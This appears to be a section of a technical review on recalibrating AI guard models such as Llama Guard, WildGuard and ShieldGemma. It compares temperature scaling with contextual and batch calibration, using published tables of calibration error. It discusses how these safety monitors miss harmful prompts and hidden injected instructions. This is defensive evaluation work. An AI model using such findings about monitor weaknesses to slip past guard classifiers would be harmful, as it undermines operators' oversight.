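### How much of the remaining error is noise?

A measured ECE is almost never zero, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose 50 verdicts fall into a bin with a confidence of 80%. On average, 40 of them will be correct, but 37 or 43 would be unremarkable. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 4.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in such a bin. ECE counts the size of each gap but not its direction, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out.

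The table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier whose verdicts are spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%. Five is the number of usable bins in Hu's ten-bin scheme.

| Test items | Average ECE from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 |
| 700 | 2.7 |
| 1,400 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |

Hu measured the corrected ECEs on about 700 items. Five of the six models ended between 3.5 and 5.1 points, not far above the 2.7 that chance alone could produce. The differences among the best three (3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 points) are too small to be meaningful at this sample size. Hu relied on pooled results because each dataset alone has only about 200 items.

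This upward bias matters much less before the correction. When a bin's true gap is 20 points, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average is about right, but when the true gap is close to zero, chance can only raise the measured gap. The reductions of 2.8 to 6.0 times are therefore more likely to understate the improvement than to exaggerate it.

There's little doubt that temperature scaling helped all six models, because the gains are far larger than the error bars. The smallest gain, for OLMo-2-7B, was 7.7 points, with standard deviations of about 1.3 across splits. These somewhat understate the uncertainty, because all 20 splits reuse the same items. Hu also resampled the items to get 95% confidence intervals for the uncorrected ECEs, which extend at most about 2.7 points on either side.

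Binning can also make a classifier look better than it is, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin cancel. In an extreme case, a huge T would push all of Llama-3.1-8B's confidences to just above 50%, into a single bin. Its accuracy is 53.6%, so the ECE would be only 3.6 points, compared with 11.8 at the fitted T. But the scaled probabilities would no longer show the operator which half of the verdicts is right 67% of the time and which only 40%. Choosing T by NLL avoids this problem because NLL penalises the loss of that information.

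Hu compared bins of equal width with bins that hold equal numbers of items. The choice made almost no difference to the uncorrected ECEs, which differed by at most 0.3 points.

Pooling several datasets can hide errors in the same way. OLMo-2-7B had an uncorrected ECE of 44.6 points on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items, but only 3.9 points on Aegis. Its accuracy on BeaverTails was about 50% and its average confidence about 94%. With T = 2.7, a confidence of 94% becomes 73%, which is still more than 20 points too high. This error isn't visible in the pooled ECE, which is 4.8 points after scaling. An operator whose traffic resembles one of the seven datasets should fit and test the temperature on similar examples.

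### Tests on eighteen guard models

Researchers have also tested recalibration on guard models and found larger reductions in ECE. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, covers 10 datasets and 18 guard models from four families: Granite Guardian (IBM), Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner, whose models write out their reasoning before the verdict. ECE ranged from 6 to 28 points before recalibration and was below 2.5 points in most cases afterward.

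The uncorrected range is credible because Lek and colleagues independently measured several models from three of these families and got similar values. ShieldGemma had an average ECE of 19.8 points at 2 billion parameters, 11.9 at 9 billion and 16.1 at 27 billion. The averages for two versions of Granite Guardian were 25.8 and 11.8 points. These figures cover only the uncorrected models.

The 2.5-point result is harder to interpret because it combines isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling. We can't tell from it which method worked best or whether an intercept made a difference, and individual models such as Llama-3.1-8B can be exceptions to it. The ECE is low enough to suggest that the fitting and test examples came from the same datasets, which would make this a result about familiar data, but that is an inference. The researchers wanted calibrated scores so that a small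 guard model could pass uncertain items to a larger one, a use that a later section covers.

The measured ECE also depends on the number of test items, because chance alone produces some error, especially in small test sets. If a guard model's corrected verdicts were spread evenly over five bins, this chance error would fall to 2.5 points at about 800 items. Far fewer items would be enough if most verdicts stayed close to 100% confidence. So an operator who fits a correction on a few hundred of their own examples and then measures an ECE of 4 or 5 points has not necessarily done worse than this study.

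### Scores at zero or one

Recalibration can do very little for some guard models. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares two guard models that classify responses to text and images. ResponseGuard outputs only a label, while a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner first writes about 238 tokens of reasoning.

ResponseGuard compares an input with a small set of learned reference points for "safe" and "harmful". Its log-odds score is the difference between the two similarities and always falls between −10 and 10. Its ECE was 4.3 points, and a single temperature reduced it to 1.5. The paper doesn't identify the examples used to fit the temperature, so the 1.5 could be slightly too low if those examples overlapped with the test examples.

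A single temperature probably works well for ResponseGuard because the classifier is overconfident by similar amounts on text and images. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points on text (89.5% versus 84.7%) and 3.6 points on images (83.5% versus 79.9%), so both need roughly the same small correction.

As noted earlier, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, and no correction can separate items with the same score.

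Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign responses. It gives a score of 1 to 850 of the harmful responses and 100 of the benign ones, and a score of 0 to the rest. Recalibration can assign one probability of harm to each group. The best choices are 89.5% for the first group, where 850 of 950 responses are harmful, and 14.3% for the second, where 150 of 1,050 are. The ECE on these responses is then zero.

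The operator still has almost no control over the guard model. Suppose they can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign responses, or ten responses. Blocking the whole first group causes 100, and no threshold divides the group. Blocking a random tenth of it would catch only about 85 of the 850 harmful responses. The actual loss was similar, as the reasoning guard kept only about 10% of its recall (the share of harmful responses it catches) at a 1% false-alarm rate.

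*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in guard models that read only text. A 395-million-parameter classifier that outputs only labels kept far more recall at a strict false-alarm rate than a reasoning guard trained on the same data.

This is probably because the reasoning reaches a conclusion before the model writes its verdict. The probability of the verdict token then mostly reflects whether the verdict agrees with that reasoning, and much less whether it is correct. In Na's experiments, regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs.

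Some scores may look tied only because their probabilities were rounded. With T = 8, log-odds scores of 12 and 20 become 82% and 92%, so an operator should check whether the logits differ before giving up on a guard model with extreme scores. Low-precision arithmetic limits how many ties temperature scaling can separate. The ResponseGuard experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so many large logits round to the same number.

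## How can a guard model be recalibrated without labels?

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all need labelled examples, and an operator who has just deployed a guard model may have none. Contextual calibration and batch calibration need no labels. Contextual calibration computes its correction from the model's output on an empty input, and batch calibration from the average output over a batch of unlabelled inputs. Researchers developed both to stop language models from favoring one label regardless of the input, not to make probabilities accurate. With two labels, each method only adds a constant to the log-odds score, so it can supply Platt scaling's intercept but not its slope.

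### Label bias in few-shot prompts

In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and a language model continues the pattern. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, depended heavily on details of the prompt. Reordering four example film reviews could change the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%.

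They traced this to three biases in GPT-3, which favored labels that appeared often among the examples, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When three positive reviews came before one negative review in the prompt, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

The usual result was a simple shift in the scores. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so a 50% threshold produced many false positives. A threshold of 68% gave 94% accuracy. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern for GPT-2 XL. Its AUROC was typically above 0.95 regardless of how the prompt examples were chosen or ordered, but its average F1, which measures label quality at a fixed threshold, hardly reached 0.8. So the model ranked the reviews well and mostly needed a different threshold.

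Guard models usually get an instruction but no worked examples, so the two biases that come from examples don't apply. If a guard model leans toward "safe" or "unsafe", its training data or the wording of its harm categories is the more likely cause.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues measure the bias by replacing the text to be classified with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They reason that an unbiased model would give "N/A" a 50% probability of being positive, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8% with one prompt. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that label received on the content-free input, which makes the corrected probabilities for that input equal.

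For a guard model, let P₀ be the probabilities on an empty input and s₀ the corresponding log-odds score. The corrected odds are

P′(unsafe)/P′(safe) = [P(unsafe)/P(safe)] · [P₀(safe)/P₀(unsafe)]

Taking logarithms gives

s′ = s − s₀

This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −s₀. The model now labels an item unsafe when its original unsafe probability is above the empty input's, rather than above 50%.

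Zhao and colleagues wanted the predicted labels to be correct, a goal they distinguish from statistical calibration in a footnote. They measured success by accuracy, which rose by up to 30 percentage points.

The choice of content-free input affected accuracy. On film reviews with one worked example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, and 74.2% with "N/A". Averaging the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string gave 79.0%, and Zhao and colleagues used this average in their main experiments.

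### Guard models on a blank message

Liu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to guard models, using a single space as the empty input. The table shows the probability of "safe" that each model gave when the user prompt was a single space. The other columns, calculated with the formula above, show how the correction changes original unsafe probabilities of 1% and 60%.

| Guard model (2023–2024) | P(safe) for a space | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | Constant added to s | 1% becomes | 60% becomes |
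|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 3.1 | +1.13 | 3% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 90 | +4.50 | 48% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 9.5 | +2.25 | 9% | 93% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 0.42 | −0.88 | 0.4% | 38% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 1.1 | +0.12 | 1.1% | 63% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 199 | +5.29 | 67% | 99.7% |

The correction would make WildGuard flag every prompt to which it originally gave an unsafe probability above 0.5%. Its odds for the space were 99.5 to 0.5 in favor of "safe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt with an unsafe probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 2 to 1, or 67%.

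The correction has the opposite effect on Aegis-Guard Defensive because the model rates a blank message as probably unsafe. After the correction, it would flag only prompts that it originally rated above 70.6%. Its developers presumably wanted a cautious model, given its name, and the correction removes some of that caution.

The constant is also imprecise when the guard model's answer is extreme. A value that rounds to 99.5% could be anything from 99.45% to 99.55%, which puts the multiplier between about 181 and 221. A guard model that is overconfident on real prompts may also be overconfident when the prompt is just a space, which would make the constant too large.

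A more basic problem with contextual calibration is that 50% may be the wrong target for a blank message. It is a sensible target for sentiment, because an empty film review gives no evidence either way, but a blank message to a chatbot is harmless, and a good guard model should classify it as safe with high confidence. WildGuard's 99.5% therefore seems right, but contextual calibration corrects it as if it were bias. Liu and colleagues interpret the confident "safe" for a space as a sign of bias in one experiment, but in another they argue that a blank response should be classified as safe. WildGuard was the only one of the six models whose average ECE on prompts got worse with contextual calibration.

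Recalibrating a guard model from its answer to a blank message is reasonable if the model misses many harmful prompts. A lower threshold helps such a model, and the answer may show roughly how far it leans toward "safe". The original Llama Guard fits this description, and its correction is moderate. But an operator without labels can't tell how much of that lean is justified.

The constant also depends on the task. For response classification, Liu and colleagues replaced both the prompt and the response with a space. Llama Guard 3 then assigned "safe" a probability of 98.8%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 82, compared with 9.5 for prompt classification. WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 77.7%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 3.5.

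An operator could instead keep the user's real prompt and blank out only the response. Llama Guard 3's outputs for a blank response, given earlier, correspond to multipliers of about 1.7 after safe prompts and 0.2 after unsafe ones. The correction would therefore make the model less likely to flag responses to harmful prompts. This might usefully cancel the prompt's influence on the verdict, but it would also cancel any legitimate reason the prompt gives to suspect the response.

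*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* also questions whether texts such as "N/A" are content-free for a language model, since nobody has verified this. Such inputs are rare in training data, so the model may respond to them unusually. The paper instead has the model write 100 inputs, continuing from the worked examples, and averages the model's label probabilities over them. This would be awkward for a guard model, which has no worked examples to continue and is trained to classify text.

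The general formula in *Calibrate Before Use* passes the divided probabilities through a softmax, which exponentiates them before making them sum to one. This doesn't change which label scores highest, which was all Zhao and colleagues needed, but it does change the probabilities. With WildGuard's values, the softmax version could never return an unsafe probability below 27%, even for a prompt that the model was certain was safe. An operator can get usable probabilities by dividing and then rescaling the results to sum to one without the softmax, as in the table.

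### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that content-free inputs fail on tasks that compare several texts. One such task, QNLI, asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to conclude that they match, which makes it look biased toward "yes". With one worked example per label, contextual calibration lowered the QNLI accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Response classification also involves two texts, the prompt and the response, so it may have similar problems.

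Batch calibration uses real inputs instead. It runs the model on a batch of M unlabelled inputs, averages the log-probability of each label over the batch, and subtracts the average from that label's log-probability on every input. With two labels, the difference between the two averages is the average log-odds score s̄, so

s′ = s − s̄, where s̄ = (1/M) Σ sᵢ

This correction again has a slope of 1 and a constant intercept. Zhou and colleagues describe contextual calibration as rotating the decision boundary and batch calibration as shifting it, but the rotation appears only when the axes are probabilities. Contextual calibration divides probabilities, which is the same as subtracting log-probabilities, so both methods shift the log-odds score.

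The method can work very well when a model leans toward one label. Suppose a guard model scores every harmful prompt −1 and every benign prompt −7. It ranks them perfectly but labels them all safe. If half of the batch is harmful, the average score is −4. Subtracting that average raises the harmful prompts to 3 (an unsafe probability of 95%) and the benign ones to −3 (5%), so every label is correct.

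Across 13 language tasks with one worked example per label, batch calibration raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4%, and that of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for strong performance. Without worked examples, which is closer to how guard models operate, the gain for PaLM 2-S was much smaller, from 63.0% to 64.1%, and contextual calibration reduced accuracy to 59.4%. Much of the benefit with worked examples probably came from removing biases those examples had introduced.

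Liu and colleagues' formula for batch calibration cannot be computed as printed. It subtracts the logarithm of b, but b is defined as minus the average probability of the label, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The minus sign probably came from Zhou and colleagues, who add a correction equal to minus the average, whereas Liu and colleagues' equation already subtracts.

Removing the minus sign makes the formula work, but it still takes the logarithm of the average probability, whereas the original method from Zhou and colleagues averages the log-probabilities. The results can differ considerably when the model is confident. If nine prompts in a batch score −4 and one scores 4, the average score is −3.2, but the average unsafe probability is 11.4%, which corresponds to a score of −2.05. The printed equation doesn't show which version produced the published results, although the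 code is public.

### Why the batch should be balanced

Batch calibration subtracts the batch's average score from each score, so the corrected scores always average zero. This is reasonable if about half of the items are harmful. If most are benign, the average should be well below zero, and batch calibration wrongly corrects for this as if it were bias.

Suppose a guard model already works perfectly, giving every harmful item a score of 4 (an unsafe probability of 98.2%) and every benign item a score of −4 (1.8%). The table shows the effect of batch calibration on this model. The last column uses the logarithm of the average probability, which is the formula of Liu and colleagues without the minus sign.

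| Harmful share of the batch | Average score | Harmful items become | Benign items become | Benign items, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 50% | none in batch | none in batch |
| 50% | 0.00 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | −3.20 | 99.9% | 31% | 12% |
| 1% | −3.92 | 99.96% | 48% | 39% |

When every item is harmful, they all end up at 50% and the guard model no longer detects anything. When one item in a hundred is harmful, the benign items rise from 1.8% to 48%. They stay just below the threshold only because they all have the same score. If half of the benign items scored −5 and half −3, the average would be the same, but those at −3 would rise to 72%, and the guard model would flag about half of all benign items.

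Real traffic is rarely balanced between safe and harmful prompts. In ToxicChat's test set of real user prompts, 362 of 2,853 are harmful, or about 13%. Liu and colleagues used each entire test set as one batch, and the harmful share of those sets ranges from 13% to 100%, with two sets containing only harmful prompts. They suspect that these differences in label balance explain why batch calibration did worse than contextual calibration for most guard models on prompts.

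*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* shows mathematically that if a model's only fault is expecting the wrong share of each label, the right correction is to multiply each label's probability by q(y)/p(y), where q(y) is the label's true share and p(y) is the share the model expects. Contextual calibration and related methods divide by an estimate of p(y) but leave out q(y), which assumes that all labels are equally common. An operator who knew the true shares could also multiply by q(y). The paper also reports an attempt to estimate q(y) without labels, but the estimates were so unstable that accuracy was worse than with no correction.

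A balanced batch doesn't guarantee success either. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested both methods on a different task, deciding whether a few lines of a computer system's log show a fault. Half of the test cases were faults, but neither method consistently improved the balance between the two predicted labels across the prompting strategies tested. This may be because a few extreme scores can shift the average a long way, so an average score of zero doesn't guarantee that half the scores are above zero. Patel and colleagues point out that the share of positive predictions isn't a measure of calibration, so their result applies to the lean toward one label, not to ECE.

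Batch calibration also makes a verdict depend on the other messages in the batch. In the table, the same benign prompt gets 1.8% in a balanced batch and 48% in a mostly benign one. Scores are therefore not comparable across batches, and ranking items from different batches can give the wrong order, although the order within each batch is unchanged. Small batches also add noise. In batches of ten drawn from balanced traffic, the average score of the model in the table would typically be off by about 1.3, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 78%. Zhou and colleagues suggest a running average over successive batches, which reduces this noise but does not correct for a harmful share that is always low.

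Zhou and colleagues also offer a version with adjustable strength, which subtracts γ·s̄ instead of s̄. A γ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a γ of 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. They chose the γ that was most accurate on 128 labelled examples per label, and average accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 75.3%. Because γ·s̄ is a constant, an operator with that many labels could instead fit Platt scaling's intercept directly, along with its slope.

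### Why overconfidence remains

Neither method changes the distance between two scores. If two prompts score 2 and 8 before the correction, they are still 6 apart afterward. Overconfidence usually means the scores are too spread out, and only a smaller slope brings them closer together.

For example, a guard model might give every item a score of 6 or −6, equally often, and be right 85% of the time with each label. Its confidence would always be 99.8%, so its ECE would be 14.8 points. Batch calibration would not change the scores, because their average is already zero. Contextual calibration that added 2.25, the constant for Llama Guard 3, would raise confidence in "unsafe" to 99.97% and lower confidence in "safe" to 97.7%, for an ECE of 13.8 points. Temperature scaling with T = 3.5 would reduce every confidence to about 85% and the ECE to nearly zero.

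A label-free method can lower ECE slightly without fixing overconfidence, because the constant it adds lowers confidence in one label and raises it in the other. It can lower ECE a lot when a model leans heavily toward one label and the constant happens to have the right sign and size. A large constant in the wrong direction can make calibration much worse, and the operator wouldn't notice without labeled data.

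With two labels, contextual calibration corrects the score by a single constant, so it never changes how the model ranks two prompts. Qwen3Guard has three labels, and each would get its own adjustment. In strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, these adjustments could change the ranking.

### What each method needs

| | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Logits or unrounded probabilities of the label tokens | The same |
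| Instruction prompt | Yes, with a blank in place of the message | No |
| Unlabelled data | None | A batch from the traffic to be classified |
| Extra model runs | One per instruction, or three when averaging three blanks | None |
| What must be true | A blank message should score 50% | About half of the batch is harmful |

When a commercial service returns unrounded probabilities but hides its instruction prompt, the operator could try submitting a blank message through the normal interface, if the service accepts one.

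An operator has to repeat contextual calibration whenever the instruction changes, for example after adding a harm category, because the model's answer to a blank message may change too. This takes a fraction of a second. Batch calibration is harder to use on live traffic, because a guard model that screens a message before the chatbot answers can't wait for a full batch. The operator has to subtract an average from earlier traffic instead, and that average will be out of date if the mix of messages changes, for instance when someone starts sending harmful prompts in bulk.

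## Do the label-free methods improve guard models?

Contextual and batch calibration do little to improve the calibration of most guard models and make it much worse for a few. The main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who applied both methods to nine guard models from 2023 and 2024. They used a space as the blank input and each whole test set as the batch. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over seven prompt datasets and four response datasets.

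| Guard model | Prompts, uncorrected | Prompts, contextual | Prompts, batch | Responses, uncorrected | Responses, contextual | Responses, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
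| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | 28.0 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | 17.8 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six models by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's by 9.7. Batch calibration raised it for all six. On responses, contextual calibration helped only the original Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive, and it nearly tripled the ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated model. Batch calibration changed most of the response averages by less than 3 points, in either direction.

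Liu and colleagues call contextual calibration "impressively effective" for prompt classification. The averages only weakly support this, since even the best average ECE is still above 15 points and much of the gain comes from two unusual datasets.

### Test sets with only harmful prompts

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain only harmful items, so almost any correction that raises the unsafe probability lowers the ECE on them, even if it would be a poor correction for mixed traffic.

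These two datasets contain 339 of the 7,406 test prompts, or about 5%. But Liu and colleagues give every dataset equal weight, so the two make up 29% of the average.

The next table separates them from the five datasets that mix harmful and benign prompts. The averages aren't in the paper but are calculated from its per-dataset results. The second column is the constant from the previous section that contextual calibration adds to the log-odds score.

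| Guard model | Contextual constant | Mixed, uncorrected | Mixed, contextual | Mixed, batch | Harmful-only, uncorrected | Harmful-only, contextual | Harmful-only, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | +1.13 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 50.4 | 45.7 | 55.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | +4.50 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 28.4 | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +2.25 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.2 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 24.1 |
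| Aegis-Guard Defensive | −0.88 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 38.2 | 49.6 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | +0.12 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 52.3 |
| WildGuard | +5.29 | 18.1 | 33.7 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 27.9 |

On the mixed datasets, contextual calibration lowers ECE only for the original Llama Guard, by about 2 points, and Aegis-Guard Defensive, by about 4.5. Llama Guard 2 has the largest gain in the published averages, but all of it comes from the harmful-only sets, where its ECE falls by almost half. On the mixed sets, its ECE rises by more than a point. The small gains of Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard Permissive also disappear on the mixed sets, and WildGuard's ECE nearly doubles.

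The harmful-only sets distort the result for Aegis-Guard Defensive in the opposite direction. Its constant is negative, so contextual calibration lowers the unsafe probability of every prompt, which raises the ECE on these sets. The published average therefore shows a gain of only 1 point.

One of the harmful-only figures is also hard to interpret. The original Llama Guard has an ECE of 68.1 points on HarmBench's prompts, but Liu and colleagues also report that it missed 49.8% of them. For both figures to be right, its correct verdicts must have averaged at most 64% confidence, even if it was 100% confident in every miss. That is possible but odd, and the two figures may come from slightly different setups. The high ECE alone doesn't prove that the model labelled most of these prompts safe.

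Harmful-only test sets are still useful because they reveal missed attacks that a mixed dataset can hide. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the calibration of the 86-million-parameter Llama Prompt Guard 2 on harmful instructions hidden in material that an AI application reads. The model's ECE was 6.2 points over all items but 90.7 points over the attacks alone, presumably because most items were benign and the model confidently labelled nearly everything safe. An average that combines harmful-only and mixed datasets, like the one for prompts here, is a poor measure of both missed attacks and overall calibration, so it is clearer to report the two kinds of dataset separately.

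### The size and direction of the constant

The effect of contextual calibration depends on the size and sign of its constant and on the share of harmful prompts in the dataset. The table shows the change in ECE for three guard models, with the datasets ordered by that share. A negative number is an improvement.

| Prompt dataset | Harmful share | Llama Guard 2 (+4.50) | WildGuard (+5.29) | Aegis-Guard Defensive (−0.88) |
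|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | +6.9 | +19.2 | −11.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | +25.7 | +24.9 | −14.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | −11.5 | −1.1 | +4.4 |
| XSTest | 44% | +1.5 | +20.5 | −7.2 |
| Aegis | 65% | −15.9 | +14.5 | +5.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | −11.5 | −4.2 | +8.0 |
| HarmBench | 100% | −15.5 | −6.2 | +8.2 |

On every dataset where either Llama Guard 2 or Aegis-Guard Defensive improved, the other got worse. Raising the unsafe probability helps mostly on datasets where harmful prompts are common, and lowering it helps mostly where they are rare. The large positive constants made results worse on ToxicChat's real user prompts.

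WildGuard's constant is so large that the correction raised its ECE on four of the five mixed datasets. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, ECE rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points. Because 68.9% of that dataset's prompts are benign, a model that flagged every prompt with full confidence would have an ECE of 68.9. The corrected WildGuard isn't far from that, so it probably flagged most of the benign prompts. The published results after correction give only ECE, so the exact number of extra false alarms is unknown.

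The original Llama Guard's constant of 1.13 is smaller, and its positive sign suits a model that misses many harmful prompts. The model's ECE fell on ToxicChat, Aegis and WildGuardMix, where it missed between 40% and 61% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of benign ones. Its ECE rose on the OpenAI dataset and XSTest, where the two kinds of error were more balanced. On XSTest, the model missed 17% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 15% of benign ones. A positive constant can't help much in that case, because it reduces misses but increases false flags.

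Contextual calibration seems to have improved Aegis-Guard Defensive by making it behave like Aegis-Guard Permissive. After the correction, Defensive's ECE is within 2.3 points of the uncorrected Permissive's on every prompt dataset and within 1.3 points on every response dataset. The two versions' log-odds scores for a blank prompt differ by 1.0, and subtracting 0.88 from Defensive's scores removes most of that difference. An operator could get nearly the same result by using Permissive without correction.

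Whether a constant helps therefore depends on the share of harmful prompts in the traffic and the kind of error the guard model makes on that traffic. A blank input can't reveal either, but even a few dozen labelled examples would give some indication of both.

### Why a blank is a poor stand-in for a prompt and its response

Contextual calibration did worse on responses than on prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the input is longer and more complex. A user's prompt and a chatbot's reply often run to several sentences each, so they have little in common with a pair of spaces. The table compares the effect of each model's constant with the change in its average ECE on responses.

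| Guard model | P(safe) for a blank prompt and response | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | Change in average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1% | 2.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2% | 124 | +7.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 82 | +6.6 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 0.42 | −7.1 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| WildGuard | 77.7% | 3.5 | +2.0 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 98.8% | 82 | +10.4 |
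| HarmBench (Mistral) | 91.7% | 11 | +8.7 |
| MD-Judge | 89.3% | 8.3 | +21.9 |

The right correction for a response depends on the prompt, but the method estimates it with the prompt left blank. For Llama Guard 3, blanking only the response gave multipliers of about 1.7 after safe prompts and 0.2 after unsafe ones, compared with 82 when both were blank. The method used 82, which is far too large for responses to safe prompts and corrects responses to unsafe ones in the wrong direction.

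For the original Llama Guard, the corresponding multipliers are much closer together, at 1.6, 0.41 and 2.7. This model was one of the two that improved on responses.

Input length can't fully explain the losses, because WildGuard lost 9.7 points on prompts and only 2.0 on responses, even though responses make the input longer. The size of the constant explains this case better, since it multiplied the odds by 199 for prompts and by 3.5 for responses.

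MD-Judge fits neither explanation well. Its multiplier of 8.3 is moderate, but its ECE rose by 21.9 points, more than any other model's. This is probably because MD-Judge wasn't overconfident to begin with, so more of its scores should lie in the middle of the range, where multiplying the odds by a constant changes the probability most. A multiplier of 8.3 raises an unsafe probability of 30% to 78%. A very confident guard model is affected less, because even a multiplier of 124 raises 0.1% to only 11%. MD-Judge also had the least room to improve, since its average ECE was already 11.4.

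The estimate from a blank prompt is fragile. When Liu and colleagues replaced the space with the word "unsafe", the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" for the prompt fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, a shift of 2.6 in the log-odds score. "Unsafe" is not content-free, so it would be an unfair choice for calibration. But if one token without context can move the score that far, an estimate based on one token is a weak basis for correcting every verdict on real conversations.

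### Batch calibration on balanced and unbalanced datasets

The harmful-only datasets also distort the results for batch calibration, but here they make the method look worse than it is. It needs balanced batches, and on these datasets it raised WildGuard's ECE from 5.4 to 27.9 points, although the model had recognised nearly all of the prompts as harmful.

On the five mixed datasets, batch calibration changed the average ECE by between −1.3 and +3.7 points. It slightly improved calibration for the first two Llama Guards and slightly worsened it for the other four models. This is much less harm than the published averages suggest.

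The averages are mixed, but calibration got much worse on some datasets that are mostly benign. On ToxicChat, calibration error rose from 8.2 to 27.9 points for Aegis-Guard Permissive and from 20.5 to 34.6 for Aegis-Guard Defensive. On the WildGuardMix responses, only 17% of which are harmful, it rose from 7.7 to 22.9 for MD-Judge. These three were the only models of the nine that weren't overconfident. Their scores are probably less extreme, so shifting them by a constant changes their probabilities more.

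The fairest test of batch calibration is a dataset that meets its assumption of balanced classes. Liu and colleagues used the whole SafeRLHF response sample, with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe responses, as the batch. Batch calibration didn't raise the ECE of any of the nine guard models, but the average fell only from 22.0 to 20.3 points, and most of that gain came from Aegis-Guard Defensive, which improved by 7.8. Most of these models are overconfident, which a constant shift can't correct. This result is close to the best case for batch calibration, since real traffic is rarely balanced and small batches add noise.

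### Newer tests on other classifiers

Two 2026 studies tested batch calibration for safety classification, but they used general-purpose models that read images and text, not guard models.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured calibration directly in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They tested seven models on two benchmarks in which 38% and 43% of the items are unsafe, and used each full benchmark as the batch. The average ECE barely changed, from 23.1 to 22.9 points, and ECE improved in only 5 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 improved from 26.4 to 16.2 on one benchmark and got slightly worse on the other. NLL improved in 9 of the 14 combinations, but its average after correction was 1.28, far worse than the 0.69 of a classifier that always returns 50%. These batches were fairly balanced,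 so the result agrees well with the one on SafeRLHF.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, studied labels instead of probabilities. They asked fourteen small open-weight models whether a request was safe in the scene shown in a photograph, and used the average score of a batch as the threshold for "unsafe", which gives the same labels as batch calibration. This worked on balanced data for models that ranked the scenes well. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter LFM2.5-VL rose from 72.8% to 79.0%, and the best possible single threshold would have given 79.1%.

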